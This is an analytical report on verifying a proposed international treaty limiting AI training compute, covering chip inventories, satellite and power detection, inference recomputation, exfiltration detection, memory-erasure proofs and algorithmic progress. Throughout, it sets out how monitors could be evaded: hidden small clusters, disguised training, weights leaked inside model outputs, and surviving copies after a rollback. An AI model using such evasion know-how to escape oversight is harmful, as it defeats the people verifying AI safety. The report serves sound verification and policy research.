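Some of the cases resemble nuclear accounting. Epoch cites a Bloomberg investigation into Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. A nuclear inspector would record the other 50,000 as unaccounted for, but that does not prove they went to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar mismatch in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of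 server exports to China.

Chinese buyers often ordered these chips a few hundred at a time, so there is no reason to think that most of the chips are in one secret cluster. But a government that wanted such a cluster could have bought from the same sellers.

### What satellites and power meters can find

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such towers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller clusters do not stand out in this way. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

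The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test didn't include sites that someone was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so a 10-megawatt data centre can hold more computing power each year.

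Electricity records have a similar limit. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other commercial customers use about as much power as the smallest of these.

### The smallest cluster worth registering

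The time a cluster needs for a training run is:

t = C / (N × r)

C is the compute of the run in FLOP, N is the number of H100-equivalents, and r is the useful FLOP each performs per second. An H100 is rated at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and developers might get 40% of that in practice, so r is about 4 × 10^14. The table uses the two limits in MIRI's draft, one for monitored runs and one for prohibited runs.

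| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Can satellites find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Yes, unless well hidden |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Not reliably |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | No |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | No |

These times depend on r. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. That is about 2.5 times as fast as the speed assumed above, so 16 chips would reach the ceiling in two years. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a violator who could train well in 8-bit arithmetic would reach the ceiling in the shorter time.

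The same formula gives the smallest cluster worth registering, N = C / (r × T), where T is the longest a violator would wait. If T is one year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP means registering clusters of about 80 chips or more, or 32 if they use 8-bit arithmetic. The draft's threshold of 16 chips relies on nobody running a secret cluster for two years. Scher and colleagues also chose 16 because few individuals own that many chips and because smaller clusters are even harder to find.

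Satellites can reliably detect only clusters more than a hundred times larger than 80 chips, so detecting those in between would depend on sales records, inspections and informants. If the ceiling were raised to 10^26 FLOP, reaching it in a year would take about 8,000 chips, which is close to the size satellites can detect. But by Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took only about 4 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a ceiling high enough to enforce by satellite would have allowed both.

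Even a limit of 16 chips could be too high. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, a job that takes 80 chips for a year today will take about 9 chips for a year in two years. The draft also prohibits more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that already exist when it comes into force. Sixteen chips could do that much in six months, or in ten weeks with 8-bit arithmetic. And if owners could train one model across separate clusters, 63 clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors can't apply that rule to chips they don't know about.

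The registration threshold of 16 H100s would at least cover some clusters that run large models, because it also applies to memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1,560. Anyone who held K3 in memory would therefore have to register, but users of smaller models would not.

Hidden chips are a more serious problem than the small legal clusters. If someone pooled 6,600 chips, 1% of the number Epoch thinks smugglers took to China, they could do 10^24 FLOP in four and a half days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. An inventory of tens of millions of chips is unlikely to be accurate enough to rule out a single run at MIRI's ceiling. A good inventory could still make it hard to hide enough chips for a much larger run, and a violator would also need a building, a power supply and skilled staff, which leave other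 traces.

### Telling training from permitted use

At a declared site, the inspector knows that the chips exist but must find out what they are doing. The most promising external sign is network traffic. During training, each group of chips calculates changes to the model's weights, and the groups then have to combine these changes, which are about as numerous as the weights. This requires much more traffic than answering customers' questions, for which the chips only need to send out text.

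Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Suppose a model has 500 billion weights, each correction takes two bytes, and each group has an outside connection of one gigabit per second. One exchange of corrections would take over two hours, and 10,000 exchanges would take two and a half years. If the same group generated 100,000 words a second for customers, at about five bytes each, it would use less than 1% of the connection.

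The method suits high ceilings better than low ones. A group of 128 chips alone could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so enforcing MIRI's ceiling would require smaller groups or additional checks. Researchers are also finding ways to train with less communication. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing text, as it does when serving customers, so some post-training may look like permitted use.

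Power draw and heat also give clues about computing activity. MIRI's *Summary* of the work suggests giving inspectors temporary access to sample jobs to learn what harmless activity looks like, so they can then monitor from outside. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a government is disguising its work.

#### Accounting for computing time

Another approach is to account for the chips' time, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The operator declares every job, and inspectors verify as many as they can, then calculate whether the unexplained time would be enough for a prohibited run. If they can explain 95% of the activity of 10,000 chips, the other 5% is equivalent to 500 chips working full time, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 58 days. To make such a run take a year, they would have to explain 99.2% of the activity, leaving the equivalent of about 80 chips. At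 a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to explain 99.92%. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty with plutonium at Rokkasho.

Inspectors could verify a declared training job by repeating parts of it. They would pick random stretches of the training record, load the model saved at the start of each one, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved version. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code or the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Power meters could help show whether the declared jobs accounted for all the computing done at the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists open problems, including detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run and estimating how much power a given job should use.

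#### Security features on and beside the chip

Inspectors could also use features built into the chips. Some chips already allow only approved software to start, or protect data while it is being used. Baker and colleagues think that improved versions of these features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip is doing. Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places could also help to prove its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

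These reports are reliable only if the key the chip signs them with stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could have another machine send reports in the chip's place. China would also have reason to distrust security features in chips designed by American companies. Baker and colleagues therefore consider separate devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing hardware.

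#### The MIRI agreement's fallback

Scher and colleagues' draft combines several of these methods with cameras and inspectors who are continuously on site. Before a training run in the monitored band could start, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in writing at the facility. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

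Koopmanschap and Barten consider the problem of declared sites solvable because shutdown is always available. They are right as a matter of engineering, but shutdown would also end the permitted uses that the agreement was meant to protect. They also assume that the host government will cooperate, and they do not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### What is ready now

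The methods that inspectors could use immediately are mostly the intrusive ones.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting chips in person and installing cameras | Ready, given access |
| Compulsory declarations and sales records | Ready, if governments require them |
| Satellite searches | Ready above about 10 megawatts |
| Switching chips off and checking that they stay off | Ready, but ends all useful work |
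| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Recognising training from power and heat | Not reliable against a determined government |
| Re-running parts of declared training | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation |
| Tamper-resistant features inside chips | Two to five years to develop, then one to four to install widely |

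The times in the last two rows assume that somebody does the work. The estimate of two to five years for secure chips first appeared in 2024. Scher and colleagues did not shorten it in late 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since then.

### How the main analyses compare

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes deliberately difficult assumptions: developers can train across many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties cover even that work. It concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Its scheme would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre to analyse the results.

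| Analysis | Main assumptions | Confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Strong political will; a well-resourced state may cheat | Likely feasible, with enough access | Inspections at once; most other methods need years |
| Baker and colleagues | Violations use thousands of chips for months; secrets must stay protected | Achievable eventually; technical methods can be evaded for now | No date |
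| Harack and colleagues | Easy training across sites; rules cover secret uses | Not today, but yes later for data centres | Five years of serious effort |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | AI chips only; governments carry out the controls properly | High for declared sites and new chips; low for hidden clusters below 10,000 | No date |

Much of the disagreement is about how much intrusion governments would accept. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they would use physical access in place of technology that doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues want a system that a military could accept without exposing its secrets, which rules out many of the methods that are ready now.

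The analyses also cover violations of different sizes. The six-layer paper's scope starts at roughly the size of a three-month run on 3,000 H100s, which would use about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times MIRI's ceiling. Its conclusions therefore provide little evidence about a run of 10^24 FLOP on a few hundred chips.

The agreement among the four is also weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the six-layer paper. Koopmanschap and Barten assume, without testing it, that the monitoring system in MIRI's draft is technically sufficient.

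Harack and colleagues disagree most sharply with Koopmanschap and Barten about small sites. If training can spread across many small sites at little extra cost, as Harack and colleagues assume, inspectors would have to find clusters far below 10,000 H100-equivalents, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail. The monitoring hardware that Harack and colleagues propose would not detect undeclared chips, even if it worked perfectly in every declared data centre.

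## Experiments: checking what a data centre runs and whether weights are gone

Inspectors who have counted the chips in a declared data centre still need to know which model those chips are running and, after a rollback, whether the deleted model is gone. Researchers have built prototypes for both checks, mostly using small models or single devices. These can verify a declared model's answers fairly well and show that a simple device has overwritten its memory, but nobody has found a test that shows no other copy of the model exists.

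### Identifying weights without revealing them

A developer can commit to one set of weights by publishing its cryptographic fingerprint. The developer makes the fingerprint by running the weights file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short number, usually 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the number, or to find a second file that produces it. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would have a 32-byte fingerprint, which would take 26 minutes to compute at a gigabyte a second.

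The commitment is C = H(r, W), where H is the hash function, W is the weights and r is a random number that the developer keeps secret. The inspector receives only C. Later, the developer loads r and W into a computer that both sides trust, and the computer recalculates C. If the two values match, these are the weights the developer committed to, and the inspector has learned nothing else about them. Without r, an inspector could hash every open-weight model, compare the results with C and learn whether the developer was using one.

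A fingerprint identifies an exact file. Further training changes the fingerprint, so inspectors could not use it to search for modified copies of a model. It also cannot show that the committed weights are the ones used to serve customers.

Fingerprints could also help verify training. Scher and Thiergart discuss having developers hash snapshots of the weights during training, which would commit developers to a record before inspectors chose which parts to re-run. This is still mostly a proposal.

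### Recomputing a sample of answers

Checks on finished models are more advanced. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a sampling program adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers, so anyone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should get nearly the same answer.

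Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, turned this into a procedure:

1. The data centre logs every prompt, answer and seed, and the version of the model that produced the answer.
2. A separate verification server picks log entries at random, so that the operator cannot predict which ones it will check.
3. The server loads the declared weights and reads the prompt and the logged answer together.
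4. At each position, it works out which token the model should have chosen, given the seed and the logged text up to that point.
5. It compares this with the logged token and scores any mismatch by how unlikely it would be in honest operation.
6. Analysts combine the scores and investigate if they are higher than honest operation would produce.

Processing a finished answer is typically three to five times faster than generating it, because the chips can process all the tokens at once. Checking 1% of answers would therefore add roughly 0.2–0.3% to the computing needed to generate them. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would give stronger assurance. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

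### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

AI chips do billions of such additions for each token. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the chip is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. Everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and gave 80 different answers. Their verifier prevents one changed token from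 affecting later ones by using the logged text at every position instead of its own output.

*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* describes tests in dozens of set-ups, in which repeated runs almost always matched to the last bit as long as the settings stayed fixed. Changing the set-up produced consistent differences rather than random ones. An inspector who knew the exact hardware, software and grouping of requests could therefore demand an exact match. But many operators use several types of chip and change their software often, so for now inspectors would have to tolerate some mismatches.

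### How much confidence a sample gives

Karvonen and colleagues measured how much tolerance this requires. They used three models, the largest with 30 billion weights, and generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. More than 98% of tokens matched when the configuration was the one declared. They then changed the configuration and counted how many tokens the verifier needed to detect the change.

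| Change to the declared set-up | Tokens needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each, or the wrong seed | 100–500 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
| Slightly more random sampling | A few thousand on matching hardware; not reliable for one model on mixed hardware |

A few pages of text are thus enough to catch an operator who substitutes a compressed copy of the model. A completely different model should be at least as easy to catch. The table does not include a lightly retrained version of the same model, which would matter more to inspectors enforcing a limit on post-training.

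A single mismatch is very weak evidence of exfiltration. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four models and found mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, but 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one. When they set an earlier detection rule to raise the alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it flagged nearly every honest stream of 250 answers.

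Their own method accumulates evidence across answers, rather like a gambler betting that the operator is cheating. The gambler's stake M starts at 1, and after each answer:

M becomes M × [1 + λ(A − q)]

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets the size of the bet. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies M by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If the operator is honest, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler makes no profit on average. Four suspicious answers in a row would raise M to 915.

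Ortega-Fernandez and Kowalczyk's team raises the alarm when M reaches 200. The chance that M ever reaches 200 for an honest operator is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The team allows another 1 in 200 for a mistaken estimate of q, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The method raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated streams for each model. It detected the more conspicuous kind of leak after a median of 6 to 14 answers, but failed to detect some slower leaks within 250 answers. The 1% limit assumes that the prompts, model and software stay the same as during calibration, so each software update might require a new calibration.

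As with chip inventories, a random sample can easily miss rare cheating. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. If it has misreported 0.01%, the chance falls to 27%. At that lower rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day could still have 100,000 false records daily.

### Looking for undeclared work

Recomputation covers only what the operator logged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes covering the rest of the traffic with a device that would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passed. The inspectors would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick any hash and require the operator to take the matching data to a secure facility,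 where a computer would check it against the declared work.

Passive splitters in the optical fibres would give each side its own copy of the signal, so neither would have to trust the other's electronics. The operator could confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors, and the inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered them. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not built the hardware. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second of a typical data-centre link, but they cite existing equipment that works at the higher speed. The device is also meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, but it would not directly detect the work.

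Other tests use measurements from the chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, including 421 runs in which the experimenters disguised training as something else. To find out whether chip data could reveal hidden training, they took about 445,000 readings, each covering nine signals. A program that sorted jobs this way would have to be very accurate to be useful at a large site. If it mislabelled 1% of 10,000 jobs a day, inspectors would have 100 errors to sort out. A government might also think of better disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws, including while it trains a model but is declared to be serving customers. An advantage of an external sensor is that its readings would not depend on the chip's own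 software.

Inspectors can also test what is in a chip's memory. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, they sent the chip a new number and timed how long it took to hash the number together with the stored data. If the data had moved elsewhere in the server, the answer arrived more than 350 milliseconds late. Running a model too large for the remaining memory pushed some of the data out and caused a detectable delay.

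If the test fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, only 20 are left for other work, and Kimi K3 would need about 78 chips instead of 20. The test could therefore help show that chips were idle during a halt, but it would hinder most permitted work on large models. It uses little power, but Monfared and colleagues have not calculated how often it would give a wrong result.

Secure hardware could make some of this unnecessary. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a chip that signs a statement of which program and model it ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as a near-term option because several cloud companies already have the hardware and could adapt it within two or three years. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation does not mention offering it for their models. Monfared and colleagues are more doubtful because researchers have repeatedly broken such environments,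 sometimes cheaply.

Current prototypes all leave gaps, and specialists should try to defeat them before any government relies on them.

### Watching for weights on their way out

Rinberg's team designed recomputation mainly to protect weights from theft. An intruder who controlled a server could hide pieces of the model in ordinary-looking answers, and the verifier would limit how much could get out unnoticed. From tests on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, the team calculated that an intruder could hide less than 0.5% of the data the answers might otherwise carry, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. The body of the paper gives a false-alarm rate of 0.01% for this result, but the abstract gives 1%.

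The time needed to leak a model is roughly:

T = S / (V × f)

Stealing a model's weights by hiding them in outgoing traffic would take S/(fV) days, where S is the size of the weights, V is the volume of outgoing traffic per day, and f is the share of that traffic that could carry hidden data. For a one-terabyte model, a terabyte of traffic a day and an f of 0.5%, the theft would take 200 days, and by then the model might no longer be worth stealing.

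A large data centre sends out far more. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same leakage estimate to 200,000 chips, all writing answers at full speed. In the worst case, an attacker who controls every answer could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. To stretch this to a year by limiting traffic alone, the operator would have to cut output from 400 million tokens a second to about 2.5 million, shutting down more than 99% of the service. Making reruns match exactly would sacrifice much less of the service, because it would reduce f instead of V. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software for exact repetition in a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

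These calculations assume that nobody has tampered with the logs or the verification server, and that the weights cannot leave by any other route. Even a slow leak could carry a small secret such as a password, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note, but the delay is still very useful for protecting a file the size of a frontier model.

Companies have their own reason to adopt this kind of monitoring, since it also detects faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks.

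### Proving that a device has overwritten its memory

Deletion is harder to verify because an inspector has to confirm that something is absent. The usual approach is to make the device store so much new data that it has no room for the old. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version. The inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then requests randomly chosen blocks of that data and times each reply. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that has kept its old contents must be missing some of the new data. Each reply has a time limit short enough that the device can't fetch a missing block from an accomplice further away.

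Suppose a device has secretly kept a tenth of its memory. It has about a 0.9 chance of answering any one query, but its chance of answering 71 in a row is 0.9^71, or less than 1 in 1,000. If it has kept only a thousandth, inspectors need about 6,900 queries for the same confidence. On an 80-gigabyte chip, a tenth of the memory is 8 gigabytes, enough for a small model, so the stricter test would be worth the extra queries.

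*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first side-by-side trial of such methods, which ran seven of them on three small controllers of the kind found in household gadgets. All seven were practical, although slow devices sometimes took several seconds, and none was best in every setting. The largest controller had 440 kilobytes of memory. An H100 has about 180,000 times as much, and nobody knows how well the results would carry over to hardware of that size.

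Filling the memory of 100,000 H100s takes 8 petabytes, which a single 100-gigabit link could deliver in a little over a week, and a data centre has many links, so the volume of data need not be an obstacle. But the weights would also be on disks and backup tapes. The erasure methods are meant to remove malicious software and aren't claimed to defeat forensic recovery of old data. Inspectors might prefer to watch the disks being shredded.

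### What one undetected copy does

An erasure proof covers only the device that the inspector tested. Suppose a company agrees to give up its newest model and return to the capability of seven months earlier. It presents 10,000 copies on chips, disks and backups, and inspectors confirm that it has destroyed them all. Their proofs don't cover a remaining 1.5-terabyte copy on a drive that the company has hidden or forgotten.

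Over a 10-gigabit connection, each copy takes 20 minutes to duplicate. If every new copy is duplicated in turn, one copy becomes more than 10,000 after 14 doublings. The company could therefore undo the rollback in under five hours, even though the inspectors destroyed 99.99% of the copies. If no copy had survived, recovery would have taken about three and a half months, assuming the company could skip half of the original work. Nuclear weapons are different in this respect, because if South Africa had hidden one of its six bombs, it would have kept only a sixth of its arsenal.

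The owner of the surviving copy might never need to duplicate it. Around twenty H100s can run a model of this size, and the owner would be seven months ahead of every competitor that had kept the agreement.

Verified overwriting does nothing to reduce suspicion that such a copy exists. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that the company kept one. A company with a hidden copy would pass every erasure test as easily as an honest one, so the figure is still 20% afterwards. Now suppose that logs, traffic records and interviews would expose a hidden copy 60% of the time. If they turn up nothing, the probability falls to:

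(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9%

With three companies in the same position, the chance that at least one has kept a copy is 25%. These probabilities are invented, but they show where the effort should go. Once inspectors have confirmed that the copies they know about are deleted, better erasure tests add nothing, and only evidence about where other copies could have gone will help.

### Custody from the start of training

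The best evidence would come from controlling a model's surroundings from the first day of training. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre, which inspectors could monitor closely. The developer would fingerprint the first snapshot, and tamper-evident logs would record each time someone opened or copied the weights. Inspectors could then trace every known copy back to that data centre.

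Inspectors could also account for the data leaving a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, although they couldn't track copies of the weights this way. If a data centre has sent out only 50 gigabytes of unexplained traffic since training began, a complete 1.5-terabyte model can't have left through its cables. The limit on unexplained traffic would have to be far below the model's full size, because compressed or distilled versions are smaller. Slow connections would make the accounting easier, since there would be less traffic to explain.

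None of this would catch someone who carried a drive out in a bag, so inspectors would also need guards, searches and cameras. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring out of their design and assume someone else will provide it. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start soonest, according to Baker and colleagues, but their value depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. These methods are therefore more likely to expose a secret training run on thousands of chips, which needs many people, than a hidden copy of the weights, which might need only one.

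Custody would also come too late for models already trained. Inspectors could check any logs a company had kept, but they could not trace every copy its staff made before monitoring began or rule out an earlier theft. A rollback of today's closed models would therefore depend largely on trusting the companies and on what their employees were willing to report, and the surviving open-weight models would still limit how far it could go. Governments could have much better evidence for future models if they set up the logs, seals and traffic monitoring before training begins.

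## Measurements: algorithmic progress and the checking of research bans

Even with a complete record of chips and weights, a fixed compute limit would become less effective as methods and data improved. Researchers have estimated the rate of this improvement in several ways.

### How researchers measure progress

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by picking a level of performance and comparing how much compute different methods need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that developers needed 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012 to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The compute required therefore halved roughly every 15 months.

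This kind of measurement can begin only once a model has reached the chosen level. It misses the progress that made the ability possible, and Hernandez and Brown thought efficiency might often improve faster before that point than after it. A government that wants to know how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous ability is falling will therefore have no data until some model has the ability.

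Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is a floor on the loss. The other letters are constants. The team then let the effective values of N and D grow each year, to represent better methods making each weight and word more useful, and estimated the yearly growth that best fitted the test results. After trying around 90 versions of the equation, they concluded that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. An eight-month halving is a 2.83-fold gain in compute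 efficiency each year.

In effect, this method counts any improvement that the growth in compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to how economists estimate productivity, as the economic growth left over after counting labour and capital. Any mistake in the equation ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress. The version that Ho's team preferred also assumes that better methods give the same proportional gain in a small training run as in a huge one.

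### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training models themselves. They swapped out one component at a time in a small modern language model and measured how much extra compute the altered version needed to reach the same loss. Most components had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, a design common before the transformer, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

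The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to typical 2023 training runs (about 10^22 FLOP), the team estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all sources, or 2.1-fold a year. Two changes, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data, accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware.

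The extrapolation is a long one. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the fitted slope would change the result considerably. The main finding is still important for a treaty, because if new methods pay off only in runs larger than the ceiling allows, the ceiling will hold up better than Ho's estimate implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this idea:

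capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until developers get more compute, so a fixed limit on training compute would eventually stop capability from growing.

But the same paper suggests another reading of Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If a treaty limited runs to 10^24 FLOP, researchers would look for methods that worked at that scale.

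In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress on small runs directly. They trained models that combined each year's published recipe with each year's public training data, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the ceiling that MIRI's team suggests, they found that better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.88-fold a year, which is slower than Ho's figure. A ban that covered only model design would have missed the larger part of this progress, which came from data.

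Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that scale-dependence would do much to slow such an explosion. Companies probably compare each new method with one only a few months old, at about the same scale, so growing compute does little to inflate the gains they measure. This is a guess about company practice, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data. If the guess is right, freezing training runs at today's size would do little to slow algorithmic progress. Cutting them back to 10^24 FLOP would do more, since some existing methods would lose part of their value.

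### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The newest data cover a broader kind of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

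OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities at around 0.70. That drop would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later rate.

Neither rate measures algorithmic efficiency, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

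The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks, in *gw's Shortform*, that the break has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it succeeded, around March 2026, it could apply two years of research and accumulated computing capacity at once. If so, the first line is unusually flat and the second is too steep to last. The data are consistent with this, since Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The measurement could also explain part of the curve's shape, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, after GPT-4, and the sample of code was small.

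Other measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning.

Pretraining figures also leave out the gains from reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models need much more compute each time someone uses them. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on most of the measures sped up around the time of that switch. Progress on one did not, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools.

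Comparing models from different developers is harder still, because loss depends on the test text and the tokenizer. Microsoft made such a comparison in November by using OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. A treaty body could arrange a similar comparison, but it would have to keep the test text secret so that nobody could train on it.

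### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a ceiling of C FLOP has to fall after t years to:

C / g^t

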